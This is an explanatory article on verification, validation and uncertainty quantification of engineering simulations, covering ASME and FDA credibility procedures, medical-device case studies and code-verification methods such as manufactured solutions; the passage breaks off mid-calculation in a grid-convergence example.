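# Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification of engineering simulations

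## What it means for a simulation to be credible

Engineers use verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) to establish how far they can trust a computer simulation for a particular decision. Such a simulation starts from a description of a physical object, such as an aircraft wing or a medical implant, and solves equations for its behaviour to calculate quantities such as stress, temperature or lift. Verification checks that the computer has solved the equations correctly. Validation compares the results with measurements of the real object. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far the true value could still lie from the computed one.

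Engineers use simulations partly because tests are slow and expensive, and partly because some tests can never take place. *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002) gives as examples the failure of a full-scale nuclear containment building, a fire spreading through a high-rise office, and a nuclear weapon in a transport accident. Engineers cannot compare such predictions with the events themselves, so any trust in them has to rest on indirect evidence. In this field, credibility means trust that the evidence justifies for a stated use. The use matters because no single level of accuracy suits every simulation, which is the founding premise of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' *Guide for the Verification and Validation of Computational Fluid Dynamics Simulations* (1998).

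### A steel bracket

As an example, a steel bracket is clamped at one end and carries a fixed load on its free tip, which must sink by less than 12 mm. A laboratory has measured the steel's Young's modulus, a measure of its stiffness, as 200 gigapascals (GPa) with a standard uncertainty of 2%, or 4 GPa. A standard uncertainty is one standard deviation, so if the measurement errors follow a bell curve, there is about a two-in-three chance that the true value lies between 196 and 204 GPa. The model treats the clamp as perfectly rigid.

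For a slender bracket the tip deflection has an exact formula, which femorph_solver's *Cantilever tip deflection*, a test case for a structural-analysis program, takes from a 1955 textbook:

δ = PL³ / (3EI)

Here P is the load, L is the length, E is Young's modulus, and I is a measure of how strongly the shape of the cross-section resists bending. Deflection is inversely proportional to E, so a 2% uncertainty in E produces a 2% uncertainty in deflection. If the model predicts a deflection of 10 mm, E contributes a standard uncertainty of 0.2 mm. The limit is ten standard uncertainties from the prediction, which looks very safe.

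This breaks down at the clamp, because real clamps give a little. If the clamped end rotates in proportion to the bending moment on it, with a rotational stiffness k, the tip sinks by a further PL²/k. This extra deflection is always downward, so the rigid-clamp model errs on the unsafe side, and measuring the steel more carefully cannot show by how much. ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, publishes a more complex version of this problem, with a hollow, tapered beam, a variable modulus and some flexibility at the clamped end. *Comparison of the V&V10.1 and V&V20 Modeling Error Quantification Procedures* (Eça, Dowding and colleagues, 2022) uses it to compare two ASME methods of estimating a model's error.

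The tip deflection is the quantity of interest, the specific output on which the decision depends. Engineers have to name it at the start, because a model can predict one output well and another poorly. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) points out that the maximum stress in a component may be much more uncertain than the average stress, so one statement of accuracy can't cover both. The context of use is the simulation's stated role and scope in answering a question. For the bracket, that role is to decide whether this design stays within 12 mm under this load. The context of use also includes the consequences of a wrong answer. A simulation of an aircraft control that could jam needs more evidence than one of a shelf that could sag, even if the equations are identical.

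### From the real object to the computed number

Getting from the bracket to the number 10 takes several steps, and each can introduce error. *An Overview of the PTC 60 / V&V 10 Guide*, which Schwer wrote as chair of ASME's committee on solid mechanics, distinguishes three models in this process.

The conceptual model is the set of assumptions about which physics matters. For the bracket, we assume that the steel is elastic, that the bracket is slender, and that the clamp does not move. A more powerful computer cannot correct for physics omitted at this stage. Schwer remarks that a clamped boundary, though easy to write down mathematically, does not exist in a laboratory.

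The mathematical model consists of equations that express those assumptions, along with the boundary conditions and input data the equations need. Simple beam theory, for instance, works well for long, thin shapes but poorly for short, stubby ones. Input data can also be uncertain. Schwer gives the example of an old experiment in which a plate was recorded only as "A36" steel. That grade has a guaranteed minimum yield strength of 36,000 pounds per square inch, but the actual plate may have been much stronger.

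The computational model is the mathematical model as implemented in software, with its numerical method, inputs and settings. A formula gives the solution for the bracket, but most real shapes have no such formula, so the software divides the object into a mesh of small pieces and solves an approximate version of the equations. *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2011) sorts the resulting errors by cause. Discretisation error comes from dividing a continuous object into a finite number of pieces, and is often the largest. Iterative error comes from stopping a step-by-step solution before it has fully settled, and round-off error comes from the limited number of digits a computer stores. Programming mistakes are the hardest to estimate, since people generally fix the ones they know about.

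The National Research Council illustrates these choices with an aluminium rod striking an aluminium plate at high speed. An analyst might need the depth of penetration to within a couple of millimetres. The analyst treats both metals as compressible fluids, neglecting their strength, then picks a numerical scheme, tables of thermodynamic properties and a grid. The code gave a depth of about 7 mm, but other choices would have given different results. The underlying laws of conservation of mass, momentum and energy are hardly in doubt, but the prediction is valid only where the most restrictive of the added assumptions holds.

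When each simulation run takes hours or days, engineers often add a surrogate model, a fast approximation fitted to the outputs of the slower simulation or to measurements. The surrogate introduces additional error. A related concept in artificial intelligence is the world model, which predicts how an environment responds to an agent's actions.

### Verification, validation and calibration

Verification has two parts. Code verification checks that the software correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, usually by running it on problems with known answers, such as the bracket formula. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular computed result. Both are needed because a program that passes code verification still gives inaccurate results when the mesh is too coarse.

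Validation compares a model's predictions with measurements to determine how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended uses. Whether the measured difference is small enough depends on the context of use, so calling a model "validated" without stating the use gives the reader very little information.

Verification has to come before validation because errors can cancel. Suppose someone enters a Young's modulus of 190 GPa in the bracket model when the laboratory measured 200 GPa. This raises the computed deflection by about 5%. If the model treats the clamp as rigid, but the real clamp flexes enough to raise the measured deflection by about 5% too, the model and test agree almost perfectly. Both faults then stay hidden until someone corrects one of them.

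Calibration is adjusting a model's parameters so that its output fits measured data, and people easily mistake it for validation. The National Research Council illustrates the difference with the problem of predicting how long a bowling ball takes to fall 100 m when the tower available for test drops is only 60 m high. The model has one parameter, the acceleration due to gravity, which is assumed for the example to be known only to lie between 8 and 12 m/s². The predicted time for the 100 m fall is therefore between 4.1 and 5.0 seconds. Calibrating the model with timed drops from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 m narrows the range. A drop from 60 m, which was not used in the calibration, then serves as the validation experiment, and the model passes it.

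The heights up to 60 m form the validation domain, the range of conditions enclosed by the experiments the model has been compared with. The 100 m drop is outside that range but in the application domain, the conditions for which people will use the model's predictions. The National Research Council concedes that even in this simple case, it is hard to formally quantify how much confidence the 100 m prediction deserves. One reason is that the model leaves out air resistance. This hardly matters for a bowling ball at these speeds, but no single value of gravity would fit a basketball's fall from every height. The difference between reality and the model's output that remains at the best parameter values is called the model discrepancy.

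The term "verification" can cause confusion because in systems and software engineering it means checking that a product meets its requirements. ASME's teaching module *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025) warns students that its concepts are distinctly different. Working groups from AIAA, ASME and INCOSE, the systems engineers' society, have agreed to draw up a "Rosetta Stone" to translate between their vocabularies, according to the conference session *Development and Application of Verification, Validation, Uncertainty Quantification Standards*.

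Formal verification, by contrast, is a mathematical proof that a system, as modelled, satisfies a specification. A draft ISO/IEC technical specification for AI systems uses the term in this sense. One could prove that the bracket model sags less than 12 mm for every modulus between 190 and 210 GPa, but the model assumes a rigid clamp, so the real bracket could still sag too far. Simulation engineers claim less for their own verification. As Oberkampf and Trucano put it, nobody can prove a complex code free of errors, and experiments can disprove a physical model but never prove it correct.

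### Error and uncertainty

The AIAA guide distinguishes between error and uncertainty, although the words overlap in everyday speech. It defines an error as a recognisable deficiency that does not come from lack of knowledge. Some errors are acknowledged, such as round-off or a deliberate simplification, and others are not, such as programming mistakes. An uncertainty is a potential deficiency that does come from lack of knowledge. For the bracket, treating the clamp as rigid is an acknowledged error, while the clamp's true stiffness is an uncertainty.

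Later usage widened "uncertainty" to cover two kinds. Aleatory uncertainty is inherent variability, such as part-to-part scatter, which more knowledge does not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it. Roy and Oberkampf use the example of a factory making half-metre parts to show that the label depends on the question. The length of any part off the line is a random variable, so its uncertainty is aleatory, but the length of one specific part is a fixed number not yet measured, so its uncertainty is epistemic. By the same reasoning, the 2% uncertainty in the bracket's modulus is epistemic if it reflects the limits of the laboratory's test on this piece of steel, and aleatory if it reflects scatter between batches.

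Whether uncertainty comes from random variation or from lack of knowledge can change a decision. The National Research Council imagines a stockpile in which each weapon has a 10% chance of failing. If the 10% comes from random manufacturing defects, the chance that two given weapons both fail is 1%. If it comes from a 10% chance that the underlying science is wrong, the chance that both fail is 10%, and so is the chance that the entire stockpile fails.

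Uncertainty quantification means identifying the uncertainties in inputs, numerics and model form, and computing their effect on the quantity of interest. The National Research Council found that analysts commonly pass input uncertainties through the model and give the other sources much less attention. For the bracket, an analyst who did this would report 10 mm with a standard uncertainty of 0.2 mm and not mention the clamp.

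### How the field acquired its standards

Operations researchers, who model systems such as factories, markets and military conflicts, began debating these questions in the 1960s and 1970s. By Oberkampf and Trucano's account, the Society for Computer Simulation published the first definitions of verification and validation. IEEE, the electrical engineers' institute, then defined both terms as compliance with requirements, and those definitions spread through software engineering. The US Defense Department wrote its own definitions. AIAA's committee on fluid dynamics, which began work in 1992, adopted the department's definition of validation word for word and amended its definition of verification to cover the accuracy of the numerical solution.

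The result was the 1998 guide. Lee, Ghia and colleagues (2016), members of the same committee, call it the first engineering standards document on the verification and validation of simulations. AIAA deliberately called it a "guide" because its committee unanimously believed that the state of the art was not ready for a standard.

Specialists in solid mechanics wanted an equivalent of the AIAA text. They formed an ad hoc group in 1999, and ASME chartered it as a committee in 2001. The committee took five years, until July 2006, to agree on some thirty pages, although Schwer recalls the "naive idea" that the AIAA text would need only light changes. Schwer adds that much of the recent progress had come from the US nuclear weapons laboratories, which rely on simulation for stockpile stewardship, meaning the upkeep of the arsenal without explosive tests. The committee added uncertainty quantification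 to its name in 2021, according to Machine Design's *Standardizing Computational Models* (2023).

ASME's March 2026 brochure lists eleven documents. The years below are those of the editions it links to, except for VVUQ 20, whose year comes from the committee's web page, *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)*.

| Document | What it covers | Edition |
|---|---|---|
| VVUQ 1 | Shared terminology | 2022 |
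| VVUQ 10 | Solid mechanics, such as stress and deflection in structures | 2019 |
| VVUQ 10.1 | A worked example for VVUQ 10 | 2012 |
| VVUQ 10.2 | The role of uncertainty quantification in solid mechanics | 2021 |
| VVUQ 20 | Fluid dynamics and heat transfer: accuracy at a given test point | 2009 |
| VVUQ 20.1 | A single measure of fit across many test points or variables | 2024 |
| VVUQ 30.1 | Scaling from experimental facilities to real nuclear power systems | 2024 |
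| VVUQ 40 | Medical devices: matching the evidence to the risk | 2018 |
| VVUQ 40.1 | A worked example for VVUQ 40, on part of a knee implant | 2026 |
| VVUQ 50.1 | The life cycle of a model, from requirements to retirement | 2025 |
| VVUQ 60.1 | Choosing simulation software | 2025 |

None of the eleven is devoted to machine learning, though a subcommittee on it, VVUQ 70, had a session listed on ASME's *In-Person Committee Meeting Schedule* for May 2026.

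### The order of the work

An engineer assessing the bracket starts from the 12 mm limit and the consequences of a wrong answer, because these determine how much evidence is enough. ASME VVUQ 40 gives a procedure for that step. The engineer then checks the software and the mesh, and after that compares the simulation with physical tests, ideally with the measurements kept from the modellers until they have committed to a prediction. If a parameter such as the clamp's stiffness needs fitting, the engineer fits it to separate data. The engineer then combines the remaining uncertainties into one total and compares it with the margin below 12 mm. If the bracket will serve in conditions that no test covered, the engineer has to justify the extrapolation. Finally, the engineer grades the maturity of the evidence and reports it to the person who decides, a step covered at NASA by NASA-STD-7009.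 Blind tests against real measurements show how accurate predictions made with this care have been, and their results are the place to start before asking how accurate learned models are, or world models meant to guarantee the safety of AI.

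## Deciding how much evidence is needed: the medical-device procedure

Checking a simulation takes time and money, so engineers must decide in advance how much checking is enough. For medical devices they can follow ASME VVUQ 40, first published in 2018 as V&V 40. The standard calls for more checking when a decision relies more heavily on the simulation and when a wrong decision would have worse consequences.

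The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medical devices in the United States, used the standard as the basis for its own guidance. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) recommends how manufacturers should show that a simulation can be trusted.

### From a question to a level of risk

The engineer first writes down the question of interest, the decision or concern that the simulation will help settle. The question should be narrow and about the device or the patient rather than the model. In FDA's 2024 webinar on the guidance, the presenter gave "is the device safe" as an example of a question that is too broad. A better question is whether an implant resists fatigue fracture (cracking under repeated loads) in the worst loading it is likely to undergo.

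The engineer then states the context of use, including what other evidence will help answer the question. For example, a company might combine simulated stresses with laboratory fatigue tests of the same implant.

The next step is to assess model risk, the possibility that the simulation leads to a wrong decision that does harm. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) explains that model risk combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the simulation contributes to the decision compared with the other evidence, so it is highest when there is no other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome of a wrong decision would be, from inconvenience to a patient up to serious injury or death. A grid turns the two ratings into one level of risk. NASA uses a similar grid for its own simulations.

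ASME's worked example, VVUQ 40.1, is about the tibial tray, the metal plate that sits on top of the shin bone in an artificial knee. Trays come in several sizes, and a simulation identifies the worst-case size for a laboratory fatigue test. Since a physical test follows, the simulation only has to rank the sizes correctly. A model that overestimated or underestimated the stress in every tray by 20% would still pick the right size. Underestimating the stress would be dangerous, though, if the manufacturer skipped the test and used the model to predict how long the tray lasts. *Experimental and computational evaluation of knee implant wear and creep* similarly uses a model of knee wear to choose which configuration to test.

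### One model, two contexts of use

*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* (Park and Lee, 2026) applies the procedure to a titanium plate used to hold a broken rib together. In the standard laboratory test, a machine bends the plate between rollers and records its stiffness and the force at which it starts to deform permanently. Park and Lee simulated this test for a flat plate with eight holes, then considered two ways a manufacturer might use the model.

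In the first, the manufacturer wants to sell longer plates, with 10 or 12 holes, and relies on the simulation alone. In the second, it wants to sell curved plates and relies on physical tests as well as the simulation. A failed plate could require another operation in either case, so Park and Lee rated the decision consequence as medium for both, and only the model influence differed.

The level of risk then determines a goal for each credibility factor. A credibility factor is one aspect of the evidence, such as the error from the mesh, the number of specimens in the laboratory test, or how closely the test resembles the intended use. Park and Lee assessed 23 of them. Each has its own scale of rigour. For the number of specimens, the scale runs from a single sample, through several, to enough for a statistical analysis. For the agreement between simulation and test, the goal depended on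 the context of use:

| | Longer plates | Curved plates |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the simulation | The only evidence | Supports physical tests |
| Model influence | High | Medium |
| Decision consequence | Medium | Medium |
| Model risk | Medium-high | Medium |
| Largest error allowed | 5%, with uncertainties estimated | 10% |
| Largest error found | 4.7%, on the flat eight-hole plate | 7%, on the curved plates |

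The 7% error on the curved plates was acceptable only because the manufacturer would have test results as well as the simulation.

Nobody tested the longer plates. The model predicted that the extra holes would change the results by less than 0.2%, which is easy to believe because the test keeps the rollers the same distance apart and the extra length lies outside them. But Park and Lee concede that the simulation would need physical tests of the longer plates before it could serve as stand-alone evidence, which was the use they had set out to assess.

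### Finding the assumptions that matter

The level of risk determines how much evidence to gather, but some of a model's assumptions matter far more than others. Engineers can sort them with a phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT). *V&V Credibility* (Beghini and Mullins, 2019) describes how Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, prepares one. The team lists the physical phenomena that could affect the result and ranks how much each one matters to one specific output. It then judges whether the equations, the code, the validation evidence and the parameter values are adequate for each phenomenon.

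For the steel bracket in the previous section, where the output is the deflection of the tip, the table might look like this:

| Phenomenon | Importance | Equations | Code | Validation | Parameter values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bending of the steel | High | Adequate | Matches the textbook formula | No tests yet | Stiffness known to 2% |
| Rotation at the clamp | High | Missing | Missing | No tests yet | Unknown |
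| Shear in the steel | Low, as the bracket is slender | Missing | Missing | No tests yet | Adequate |

The clamp is the obvious priority because it is important and the model does not represent it. The missing shear equations hardly matter. Beghini and Mullins treat the table as a prerequisite for a more detailed assessment of the evidence. The table's main weakness is that it depends on what the team knows, so the clamp would not have a row if nobody had thought of it.

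### What FDA asks for

FDA wrote its guidance partly because companies often gave no clear reason to trust their models. Its recommendations are not legally binding. The guidance covers models based on physical or biological principles, but not machine learning. FDA has drafted a separate credibility framework for AI in drug development.

The guidance also accepts a wider range of evidence than VVUQ 40, which assumes that engineers will validate a model with laboratory tests designed for the purpose. Such tests suit a model of how much a metal implant heats up in an MRI scanner, because clinical data on heating would be very hard to collect. They often make no sense for software that simulates an individual patient to help a doctor choose a treatment. FDA therefore lists eight kinds of evidence:

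| Evidence | What the company does |
|---|---|
| Code verification | Checks that the software solves its equations correctly |
| Calibration | Shows that the model can fit measured data |
| Bench validation | Compares the model with laboratory tests |
| In vivo validation | Compares the model with data from animals or patients |
| Population-based validation | Compares a group of simulated patients with statistics from real ones |
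| Emergent behaviour | Shows that the model reproduces known effects that nobody programmed into it |
| Plausibility | Argues that the equations and assumptions are scientifically reasonable |
| Numerical error and uncertainty in the conditions of use | Estimates both for the simulations that will inform the decision |

FDA does not rank these. According to Pathmanathan's webinar slides (2024), a submission should include code verification, an estimate of the numerical error, and some evidence that the model can reproduce real-world behaviour. Any of the three kinds of validation would satisfy the last item, but so could calibration, emergent behaviour or plausibility. A model can do well on the last three without predicting any measurement that its developers had not already seen.

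The full procedure has nine steps. The company states the question, the context of use and the risk. It then chooses its evidence, sets a goal for each credibility factor, and explains why the planned evidence would be enough. At this point it can ask FDA to comment on the plan through a Q-Submission. Finally, it does the work, judges whether the results are adequate, and writes a report on the model's credibility, separate from the report on the simulation results. If it has missed some of its goals, it can still argue that the evidence is sufficient.

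### A simulated patient on a ventilator

Hennigs, Danielson and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation*, worked through these nine steps for a model of a patient on a ventilator, which they want to use to test software that weans patients off the machine. The software monitors how fast and how deeply the patient breathes, and how much carbon dioxide they breathe out, and adjusts the air pressure accordingly. The questions of interest include whether the software would keep all of these within acceptable ranges, and how often the ventilator would be out of sync with the patient's breathing. The team assessed only the model, leaving tests of the software on simulated patients for later.

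They rated the model's influence as medium, because laboratory tests, in vivo studies and clinical data would also inform the decision about the software. They rated the decision consequence as low, because alarms, clinicians and later tests would prevent a mistake from harming a patient. The model risk was therefore medium-low.

The team would accept a result if it fell within a 90% confidence interval of the comparison data, or if its average error was no more than 10%. Where neither criterion applied, they would accept a well-reasoned justification.

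The model passed all five tests against published data. For example, the simulated levels of oxygen and carbon dioxide in the lungs stayed within the 90% interval as the volume of air breathed per minute changed. Simulated mismatches between patient and ventilator differed from the published results by less than 5%. The model also reproduced the trapping of air in the lungs when breathing was fast and the airways were narrow, an effect that nobody had programmed into it.

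A harder test used recordings from four real patients. The team fitted the model to one part of each recording, then fixed the fitted parameters and predicted a later part. For the patient used as the main example, the typical error in lung volume was 42 mL, compared with 131 mL before fitting. Across the four patients, the typical error ranged from 21 to 118 mL, and was largest for a patient whose ventilator settings changed during the later part. The weaning software adjusts a different setting, but because its purpose is to change settings, this patient's result is probably more relevant to the intended use than the other three.

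The team then rated the evidence on 79 criteria, from 1 (weak) to 4 (very good), and the average was 2.15. The test on real patients scored lowest, at 1.58, partly because it included so few patients. Plausibility, which rests on published literature and expert opinion, scored highest, at 3.29. Hennigs and colleagues concluded that the model was good enough for medium-low-risk testing before clinical trials, and that riskier uses would need more patients and independent data.

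However, they had not finished verifying the code. They had checked basics such as whether the units were consistent, but had not completed a structured review or tested whether smaller time steps would change the results. They say they will have to re-evaluate all the validation results once this work is done, and that the work must be complete before anyone uses the model in a regulatory submission. Until then, the good agreement could be partly due to errors that cancel out.

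### Replacing physical tests and trials

Simulation has made the most progress in replacing laboratory tests. FDA describes virtual testing of devices, such as calculating the stresses in a metal implant, as very well established. Even for a single device, how much simulation can replace depends on the question. According to *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves*, simulation may fully replace laboratory tests of how well blood flows through an artificial heart valve, but engineers still need to combine simulations with experiments to assess whether the valve causes clots or damages blood cells.

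Simulation can also replace some animal testing. Hennigs and colleagues intend their ventilator model as an alternative to it. As a precedent, they cite the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which regulators accepted for preclinical tests of automated insulin delivery systems.

By 2021, according to Viceconti and colleagues, drug companies routinely used models, under well-defined conditions, in place of certain human studies of drug interactions, dosage, and treatments for children and people with rare diseases. Many of these models predict a population's average response, and developers fit them to clinical data, so they are often simpler than a model of a device inside a body. In June 2026 the agency published *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development*, its guidance on using models for medicines.

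More ambitiously, an in silico clinical trial simulates a device in a large group of virtual patients who represent the people it is meant for. FDA called this an emerging method in January 2024. *Credibility Assessment of the Patient-Specific Modeling of the Aneurysmal Ascending Thoracic Aorta* notes that companies have used modelling to help win approval for devices, but that its adoption as a standard tool is still under evaluation.

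At the FDA webinar, someone asked whether a device in Class III, the highest-risk category, could win approval on simulation alone if clinical testing was impractical. Finn Donaldson, who leads one of the agency's review teams, replied "in theory, absolutely", but expected it to be very difficult because the model's influence would be as high as possible and the consequence of a mistake would be close to the maximum. He thought combining real clinical data with simulated data would be easier.

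### How much rests on judgement

The company seeking approval also states the question, rates the risk, proposes the goals and is the first to judge whether it has met them. Both cases above show how this can lower the standard of evidence.

Hennigs and colleagues describe the decision as whether the weaning software is safe for patients. FDA advises rating the consequence by what would happen if the answer were wrong, regardless of the model's role. Unsafe software could injure patients, which is hard to reconcile with a low rating. FDA does let companies consider how likely the harm is, so it is reasonable to take alarms and clinicians into account. But the team also counted later testing, which it had already used to justify a lower rating for influence, so the same tests reduced the risk level twice.

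In VVUQ 40, the goals are supposed to follow from the risk, but Park and Lee set some of theirs to match the evidence they had. They tested the flat plate under only one set of conditions, and their goal for the number of test conditions was the lowest grade on the scale. They explain that the goals were "moderated in proportion to the available evidence".

Park and Lee also chose the friction between the plate and the rollers by trying several values and keeping the one that best matched the experiment, then used the same experiment to validate the model. With the chosen value, all five outputs were within the 5% limit. Two of them differed from the measurements by more than the estimated uncertainty, but Park and Lee accepted them because the errors were below 5%. With half as much friction, one of the five outputs would have been 9% off.

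*In silico medical device testing*, which assesses a model of spinal implants, also acknowledges "a certain degree of interpretation" in choosing the activities and judging how rigorous they were.

FDA does not dispute this. Brent Craven, a science adviser at the agency, said in the webinar that deciding how much evidence is enough is "somewhat subjective sometimes", and that even VVUQ 40 has no way to quantify a model's final credibility. Donaldson added that some factors can fall short of the overall level of risk while others exceed it. To address this, the agency makes companies justify their choices in writing and encourages them to submit their plans before they do the work. An early review makes it harder to lower a goal after a disappointing result, but it is optional. A reviewer with no stake in selling the device must still use judgement to make the final decision.

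Basing the goals on the decision can make them less arbitrary. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* does this for a simulation of blood flowing through a narrow channel, which is used to decide whether the forces in the fluid are low enough to leave red blood cells intact. It compares the model's error with the gap between the predicted force and the level that would damage the cells. For the bracket, if the deflection limit is 12 mm, a 5% error could reverse the decision when the predicted deflection is 11.8 mm but not when it is 10 mm.

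Even a well-chosen goal cannot make up for a mistake in the context of use. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of engineers who have used synthetic bone in a laboratory to validate a model of the bone around a hip implant. To apply the model to patients, the engineers have to specify the patients' bone density and how many steps the patients take in a year. If they get these wrong, they can draw the wrong conclusion even though the model passed every test.

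## Checking the software and the numerical error

The ventilator team left part of its verification until after validation, which is risky. Roache (2019) explains why in *The Method of Manufactured Solutions for Code Verification*. A developer who compares a faulty program with an experiment and finds good agreement has validated the model and the bug together, so anyone who later programs the same model correctly will get different results. Roache adds that this has been a problem with turbulence models, partly because of coding errors and partly because developers did not document their models fully.

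### Order of accuracy

Discretisation error depends on the spacing h between the points of the grid. For most methods, once the grid is fine enough, the error is roughly proportional to a power of the spacing:

error ≈ C × hᵖ

The exponent p is the order of accuracy. Halving the spacing halves the error if p is 1 and divides it by four if p is 2.

Mathematicians can work out the order a method should have, its formal order, on paper. For example, a common way to approximate the second derivative of a function u at a point x is the central difference, which uses the point and its two neighbours:

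u″(x) ≈ [u(x − h) − 2u(x) + u(x + h)] / h²

Expanding the right-hand side as a Taylor series gives the true second derivative, plus h²/12 times the fourth derivative, plus smaller terms. The leading error term is proportional to h², so the formal order is 2.

The observed order is the one the program achieves in practice. To find it, an engineer runs the program on two grids for a problem with a known answer, and compares the errors:

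p = ln(E_coarse / E_fine) / ln r

Here r is the ratio of the two spacings. A bug in how the program approximates its equations usually makes the observed order lower than the formal one, or stops the error from shrinking at all.

*Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation* (Roy, 2004) lists four ways to judge a code, from weakest to strongest: having an expert decide whether the output seems right, measuring the error against a known solution, checking that the error shrinks on finer grids, and checking that it shrinks at the expected rate. Roy recommends the last because it is the hardest to pass, and so the most sensitive to mistakes.

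### Manufactured solutions

The order test needs an exact answer, and few realistic problems have one. Those that do are often too simple to test much of the code. Roache notes that some early claims about the accuracy of commercial fluid dynamics codes relied on textbook flows of this kind. The advection terms, which describe how the fluid carries its own momentum along, are zero in these flows, so a code could have them completely wrong and still get the right answer.

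The method of manufactured solutions gets around this by working backwards. The tester picks an answer, then works out which problem it solves.

A rod of length 1 has a temperature u that obeys −u″ = f, where f is the heat supplied at each point, and both ends are held at zero. The tester chooses u = sin(πx), which is zero at both ends. Differentiating it twice gives −π² sin(πx), so the heat source must be f = π² sin(πx). The tester gives the program this source and the end temperatures, but not the answer, and has it solve for u with central differences. A spacing of 0.1 gives nine simultaneous equations for nine unknown temperatures.

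The largest error is 0.00827 when h = 0.1, 0.00206 when h = 0.05 and 0.00051 when h = 0.025. Each halving of h divides the error by about four, so the observed order of accuracy is 2, as expected.

Suppose the program has an off-by-one bug that sets the temperature to zero at the last point before the right-hand end instead of at the end itself. The largest errors become 0.309, 0.156 and 0.078. They still shrink towards zero, so a tester who only checked for convergence might accept the program. But they only halve with each refinement, so the observed order has dropped to 1.

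The choice of solution matters too. Suppose the problem fixes the slope of the temperature at the right-hand end instead of its value, and the programmer approximates that slope crudely, from the last two points alone. This approximation is only first-order, but with u = sin(πx) the program still appears to be second-order. The leading error in the slope is proportional to the second derivative at the end of the rod, where sin(πx) happens to have a second derivative of zero. Choosing u = eˣ instead, with the source and end conditions to match, exposes the mistake:

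| Spacing h | Correct program, u = sin(πx) | End value one point early, u = sin(πx) | Crude slope, u = sin(πx) | Crude slope, u = eˣ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00827 | 0.309 | 0.0259 | 0.132 |
| 0.05 | 0.00206 | 0.156 | 0.0065 | 0.067 |
| 0.025 | 0.00051 | 0.078 | 0.0016 | 0.034 |
| Observed order | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For this reason Roy advises choosing smooth functions whose derivatives do not vanish, and making sure no term in the equations dominates the others. The solution does not have to be physically realistic, since the test is purely mathematical.

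The method works just as well on equations that nobody can solve directly. Burgers' equation, a simple stand-in for fluid flow, contains the product of u and its own slope:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − α ∂²u/∂x² = Q

One of Roache's examples picks u = sin(t) eˣ. Substituting it into the left-hand side gives the source term straight away:

Q = cos(t) eˣ + sin²(t) e²ˣ − α sin(t) eˣ

The source terms for a full set of three-dimensional flow equations can be very long, so testers use symbolic algebra software to derive them and write them as code. Roache and a colleague first used the method in the 1980s on a program with about 1,800 lines of dense Fortran, which they could not have checked by reading.

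### How many bugs the method finds

Salari and Knupp, of Sandia National Laboratories, describe a blind test they ran of the method in *Code Verification by the Method of Manufactured Solutions* (2000). Salari had written and verified a program that solves the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Knupp put mistakes into it, and Salari tested the altered versions without knowing what had changed. The 21 cases included one placebo with no mistake.

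According to Roache, the tests caught all ten of the mistakes that would have made the solution less accurate, along with several less serious ones. As expected, they missed several formal mistakes that do not affect the order of convergence. For example, the tests will not detect a mistake that makes the program take longer to reach the same answer. The result is impressive, but it comes from a small sample of bugs planted in one program, tested by the person who knew that program best.

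The test can miss bugs whose errors shrink at the same rate as the numerical method's own, as *Rigorous Code Verification* (Mousseau, Krueger and Hassan, 2019) points out. In a second-order program, a bug that adds an error proportional to h² makes the answers worse but leaves the order at 2. The test also does not check approximations unrelated to the grid, such as how far from an aircraft the modeller places the outer edge of the simulated air.

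It can also be too sensitive. Roache says newcomers tend to doubt that it will detect subtle errors, and later complain that it detects too many. A first-order approximation at a single boundary point may barely change the answer, but it can reduce the order of the entire solution to 1.

Rider, who reviewed Roache's work, objected that the source terms are difficult to produce and prone to error. One case Roache describes gives this some support. A team's algebra software wrote constants in the source terms with too few digits, which spoiled the first round of tests. Roache accepts that the method is a burden but thinks the alternative, testing on simplified textbook problems, is worse. If a code has 100 combinations of options to test, one manufactured solution for each means 100 grid studies, while ten textbook problems for each would mean 1,000.

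According to Roache, a 2015 assessment by Roy concluded that users generally should not assume that the developers have done all these checks, whether the code is commercial, open-source or from a government laboratory.

### Comparing independently written codes

Another way to look for bugs is to give several programs the same problem and see whether they agree. This is usually impractical because scientists tend to share code rather than write their own. The seismic industry was an exception because the companies that processed underground soundings for oil exploration were rivals and kept their software secret.

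*How Accurate Is Scientific Software?* (Hatton and Roberts, 1994) describes a four-year comparison of these programs. About 15 companies had independently developed large Fortran packages over 20 years, using the same or similar published mathematics. Hatton and Roberts ran nine of the packages on the same data with the same settings. The average difference between the results grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code that the data passed through. *The T Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) reports that the packages agreed to six significant figures at the start of the processing and to only one by the end. Hatton considered and rejected other explanations, and attributed the disagreement to faults in the software.

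The packages in the study were commercial products that customers relied on to decide where to drill, so amateur programming can't explain the result. But the study is three decades old and covers one industry, and few people have repeated it. In *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, Hatton complains that researchers have put much more effort into counting software defects than into measuring how those defects affect results.

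Comparing two codes shows that at least one is wrong if their results differ, but matching results may come from a shared mistake. The documentation of Nalu, a fluid dynamics code, therefore does not count code-to-code comparison as rigorous verification and uses manufactured solutions instead.

### Estimating the error in one result

For a real design, nobody knows the exact solution, so the engineer has to estimate the error from how the answer changes as the grid gets finer.

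Suppose the engineer computes the deflection of the steel bracket on three grids, halving the element size h each time, and gets 9.600, 9.900 and 9.975 mm. If the grids are fine enough, each result should equal the exact solution plus an error of C × hᵖ. The engineer can then use the three results to solve for the three unknowns (the exact solution, C and p).

The first change is 0.300 mm and the second is 0.075 mm, which is four times smaller. The observed order is therefore:

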